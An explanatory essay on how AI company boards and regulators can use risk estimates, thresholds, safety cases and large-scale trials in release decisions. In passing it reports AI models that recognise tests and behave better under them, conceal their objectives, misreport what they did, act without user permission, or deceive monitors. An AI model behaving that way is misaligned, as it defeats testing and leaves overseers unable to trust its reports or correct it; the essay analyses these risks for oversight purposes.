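A company's directors can ask for those data. They could have staff forecast how many agents will escape or cheat in the next quarter, score the forecasts, and learn within a year or two whose judgement on the early steps deserves attention. They should also remember the banks that chose models which made their risks look smaller. An AI company's managers have the same incentive to favour a low estimate, and no outsider can check their count of escaped or cheating agents.

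## Using AI risk estimates in release decisions and regulation

The directors of an AI company cannot wait for forecasters to build a track record, because every few months managers want to start another long training run or release another model, and somebody has to approve or refuse it. A company can prepare by setting limits in advance, either on the estimated risk or on what a model can do.

### Limits on risk and limits on ability

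A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of harm of a stated severity. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model's developer must add safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare the two for "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. They found that three leading companies had published capability thresholds, but that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the risk they would accept.

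OpenAI applied a capability threshold in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "Critical". The company then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools. It could do this without estimating how likely an attack was, but a director who knows only that a model is "Critical" and has extra safeguards can't tell whether the remaining risk is one in ten or one in a million.

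Koessler and colleagues suggest deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then maps how a model could lead to harm and looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit.

Suppose a company decides that a new model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a cyberattack that causes over $10 billion of damage. Its analysts think 100 criminal groups attack suitable targets each year. They also think that, without the model, each group has a 1% chance of breaking in, and 1 in 1,000 break-ins causes that much damage. The existing risk is therefore 100 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.1% a year. The model would add another 0.1 points if it raised every group's success rate to 2%, so that rate is the capability threshold. If safeguards kept 90 of the groups from using the model, it could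 raise the success rate of the other 10 to 11% before reaching the company's limit.

All these inputs are invented, and a real company would not know them well. With 1,000 groups instead of 100, the threshold without safeguards falls from 2% to 1.1%. Testing a model against the threshold is also laborious, because testers would need about 2,300 attempts with the model and another 2,300 without it to reliably detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

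To do the calculation, the company must at least consider likelihood. Koessler and colleagues complain that companies mostly ask whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely it is to do so. A company that ignores likelihood may set its thresholds too strictly, because criminals may lack access to the model or their targets may improve their defences.

### Why the estimate should not decide alone

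Koessler and colleagues want companies to set a limit on risk beforehand, because managers who see an estimate after spending heavily on a model will be tempted to call the risk acceptable. They also argue that a limit connects the estimate to a decision, so a company cannot commission a risk study and then ignore it. A company can use the same limit for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which helps it divide its safety budget sensibly, though they concede that it could do this from the estimates alone.

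Risk thresholds also suit regulators who do not know which safeguards will work in two years, because a regulator can set the limit and leave the company to find a way to meet it. But the regulator then has to check the company's estimate, which takes a lot of expertise and may require the regulator to make its own estimate.

The main objection is that the estimates are poor, partly because nobody has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about the criminals and terrorists who might use them. Koessler and colleagues also accept that a strict limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest having different people estimate different steps on the path to harm, so that no one can easily manipulate the final estimate. This would help, but the result could still be wrong if whoever multiplies the estimates treats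 related steps as independent.

Another difficulty is that someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, including how to value lives and how cautious to be when there is little evidence. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, but do not write them down.

They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. If a model crossed a threshold, the company might have to run further tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. The company could also keep a capability threshold that looked too lax given the risk estimates, if the model's benefits were large or the company had good reason to distrust the estimates.

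This is sensible given the quality of the estimates, but it lets directors explain away any result they dislike. The mining company Vale had a numerical limit, but it did not prevent the dam collapse at Brumadinho. An AI company's board could make the limit harder to ignore by recording the estimate and the limit before each release, along with its reason for going ahead if the estimate exceeded the limit.

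### Numbers that a company could adopt

Koessler and colleagues do not propose a number for AI. They mention a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon, but only to illustrate that companies already accept some risk. Other figures in the debate have very different origins:

| Who | Harm | Figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Something going "really badly" | 1% is already too high | The severity of the outcome |
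| Craig Kaplan | AI catastrophe | Below 0.01% | What he thinks his own design could achieve |
| Arthur Compton, 1940s | The first nuclear test igniting the atmosphere | About 3 in a million | The risk at which he would have called off the test |
| British officials | 1,000 deaths from transporting dangerous goods | 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable | An existing limit in another industry |
| Swiss officials | 1,000 deaths from a fixed installation or tunnel | 1 in a billion a year is unacceptable | An existing limit in another industry |

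Compton was a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, and his figure comes from an interview he gave to the novelist Pearl Buck. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and his colleagues urged AI companies to calculate a similar probability, which they call the Compton constant, before building systems more intelligent than people. Directors would then have an estimate, but they would still need to decide the highest probability they would accept.

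Most regulators have copied their limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. An AI company that did the same could choose almost any limit, since the British limit in the table is 100,000 times higher than the Swiss one. The alternative is to weigh AI's benefits against its harms. Shipping regulators have made this kind of comparison using revenue to measure benefit, but revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery, for example.

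A risk figure also means little unless it is clear which dangers it covers. American launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. An AI company that applied the 100 in a million limit separately to each of 20 dangers would accept a total risk of up to 2,000 in a million.

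Comparing a model with other companies' models can weaken a limit even more. Suppose four companies each have a model that could help criminals carry out the same attack, and any one of the models would raise the annual risk of that attack from 0.1% to 0.5%. Each company can truthfully claim that its model adds no risk, because criminals could use the other three. All four would pass a limit on added risk, although together they have made the attack five times as likely. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

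In December 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI developers adopt a shared series of thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the threshold would be or how a company would pass the check.

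### What directors receive

OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees them. Under OpenAI's October 2025 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can demand more safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own thresholds would permit it.

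Paul Christiano sits on that committee and, as Raj reports, is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. He has written that the industry is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to "an acceptable level", but the statement Raj quotes does not give a number for that level. A committee with the power to stop a release can therefore use that power without a numerical limit, but its members may have quite different views of what level is acceptable.

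Anthropic's board gets much of its information from risk reports, which are supposed to explain how dangerous the company's models are and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specifies when the company must write these reports, what it may redact and how it chooses outside reviewers. When Anthropic introduced the reports in February 2026, it planned to publish one every three to six months and to require outside review only in some circumstances. In 2025, the nonprofit METR had reviewed a trial report in which Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as very low but not completely negligible. METR agreed with that rating.

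Anthropic also used verbal ratings such as "very low" and "low" in its July and September 2026 system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Such words mean different things to different professions. American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for a probability of 5% to 20%, while European drug regulators call a side effect "very rare" if it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. A director who reads "very low" might have either range in mind. If the rating rises from "very low" to "low", the director can't tell whether the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

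Anthropic can fairly reply that a number would suggest more precision than it has. Intelligence analysts deal with the same problem by publishing a scale that ties each phrase to a range of probabilities. With such a scale, a board could at least compare the rating with a limit, and next year's directors could judge whether the authors had been too confident.

It also matters who can overrule the directors. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect most of Anthropic's board, but the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. He considers the trust a good governance body but not one designed for AI safety.

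### A warning to investors

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus devotes 93 of 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

Press accounts of the prospectus quote many such warnings but no probability of catastrophe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, mentions chief executive Dario Amodei's personal estimate that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity. That is at least 1,000 times a 0.01% limit, but it covers every company's AI, so Anthropic could argue that its next model adds very little. Each of the four companies above could argue the same.

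Anthropic has reasons to avoid giving a figure for AI risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the company warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti, a business school dean, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about that harm. A prospectus cannot serve this purpose because it is meant to inform investors.

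Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion despite this warning and that its share price rose 17% on the first day. These figures don't show that investors think a catastrophe is very unlikely. A shareholder can lose only the price of the share, and no other investment would pay off after human extinction either. The share price would therefore be much the same whether buyers put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or 5%.

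### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer has to show that the system is safe, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

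OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, a standard it calls an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

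According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the proposed procedure requires the case to cover the model's training, the isolated computers that contain it and the monitoring of its behaviour. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate assessment of the risk. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the training run. The board's safety committee has access to the case. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time.

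The dissenting report addresses a known weakness of safety cases, which is that the people who prepare them may assume the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A writer whose job was to find fault might have questioned that assumption. However, the dissenter at OpenAI works for the company and has colleagues who want the run to continue.

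A safety case can omit a probability, but it must define "safe enough". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes the phrase to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, which leaves the developer to decide what risk is acceptable. A probability would still help reviewers test the argument. Suppose OpenAI's training, containment and monitoring each fail to stop a dangerous action one time in 100. If those failures are independent, all three safeguards fail together one time in a million. But they may share a cause of failure, as the reactor's generators did. If a model that has learned to hide its aims from its trainers can always hide them from the monitors too, all three fail together one time in 10,000. Reviewers should therefore focus on whether one kind of deception could defeat two safeguards.

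### What governments require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework that explains the thresholds they use to identify models with dangerous abilities.

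California's act specifies the size of the disaster but not its likelihood. It describes the risk only as "foreseeable" and "material", so a developer could comply without calculating a probability. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people specifies both size and likelihood.

The European Union comes closer to requiring one. Its AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Companies can show that they comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they must estimate both the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. They must also define risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, leave a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. But they choose the tiers themselves, and they may express an estimate as a range of percentages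 or in words such as "moderate".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both sets of rules, and uses "systemic risk" to include California's catastrophic risks. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious dangers. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An incident that killed 60 people could therefore be catastrophic under California's law but fall below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

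Illinois has added audits, so an auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures. Those procedures will include a probability only if the company chose to put one in. In September 2026 six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could have all three without estimating a probability. The accord is also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

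Of these measures, only the European code calls for a probability estimate, which can be given in words rather than numbers. This is defensible while the estimates are so poor, because a compulsory number might be as unreliable as the capital figures that the Basel Committee stopped accepting from banks. But regulators then cannot compare two companies that both call their risk low.

### Three million trials

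Suppose an AI company wants to release an agent that can work on its customers' computer systems. The directors decide to accept at most one serious failure, such as wiping a customer's records, per million uses. They expect ten million uses a day, so an agent that just meets this limit would cause about ten serious failures a day.

Testers can use the 3/*n* rule applied earlier to the insurer's clean years. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of serious failures is below one in a million, they need about three million trials without one. If they see one failure, they need about 4.7 million trials in total. Running the trials may be cheap, but people would need 250,000 hours to check three million results at five minutes each, so the company would probably have another AI model check them. If that model missed half of the failures, the company would need six million trials without a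 detected failure.

The trials must also be independent. Testers could easily produce three million trials by making small changes to 1,000 basic tasks. If the agent's failures depend mostly on the basic task, those trials may be little more informative than 1,000 independent ones, which would only show that the failure rate is below about 3,000 per million.

A more serious problem is that some models can tell when they are being tested. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote Anthropic's admission that this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Suppose the agent never fails when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would with a customer. Only the tests it fails to recognise are informative:

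| Share of tests that the agent recognises | Informative trials out of 3 million | Highest failure rate consistent with a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 million | 1 per million uses |
| 90% | 300,000 | 10 per million |
| 99% | 30,000 | 100 per million |
| All | None | No upper limit |

The testers do not know which row applies. They can look for signs that the agent has noticed a test, but Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned its models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour. A director who hears "no failures in three million trials" should ask how the testers know that the agent took the trials for real work.

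### Decisions that need less evidence

The board needs far fewer trials to justify refusing a release. Suppose the company's previous agent exceeded its instructions in 10 of 1,000 tests, and the new one does so in 30 of 1,000. If the agents were equally reliable, a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 700 comparisons. The directors therefore know that the new agent is less reliable, though they still don't know how often either agent would cause a disaster.

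OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without asking the user's permission. Her explanation did not include a probability of catastrophe, and OpenAI didn't need one to make the decision.

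Bad test results are also more trustworthy than good ones. A model that recognises a test has a reason to behave better than usual but little reason to behave worse, so a clean record may be misleading. Some failures do come from unrealistic tests, for example when a model treats the exercise as a game. The company can check for that by repeating the test in a more realistic setting before deciding.

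A board can also approve rules for stopping work when the evidence is unclear. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's teams should pause an activity if they get an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold in August while it tried smaller ones and gathered evidence about their behaviour. The company loses time and computing power during such a pause, but can end it when it learns more.

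To decide whether to adopt a safeguard, a board may only need to know the break-even probability, which is the chance of disaster above which the safeguard is worth its cost. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If the extra computing cost $100 million a year and the monitoring halved the chance of a disaster costing the public $200 billion, it would be worth buying if the annual probability of that disaster without it were above 1 in 1,000.

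Holding back a model is harder to judge, because competitors may not wait. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic considers a continuous series of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". A board that thinks its rivals are less careful might release a model it would otherwise have delayed. Directors who do this should write down how much risk they think the delay would add. Otherwise, they could use competition to justify any release.

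The directors also have options between refusing to release the agent and releasing it to everyone. They could start with a group of customers who together use it 100,000 times a day. If the true rate of serious failures were 100 per million, the company would see about ten on the first day and could withdraw the agent. After a month without a serious failure, it would have the three million trials it needed, all in real conditions. This works only if the company keeps the model on its own computers, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

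A limited release can still miss a rarer and much worse failure. Suppose one use in 10 million causes an irreversible disaster. A month of limited use, with about three million uses in total, would pass without a disaster about 74% of the time. After full release, at ten million uses a day, the company should expect an average of one a day. The board therefore needs to ask how much harm a single use could do, and to withhold any access that would let one failure become a catastrophe. For example, an agent with read-only access to a customer's records cannot delete them, however often it fails.
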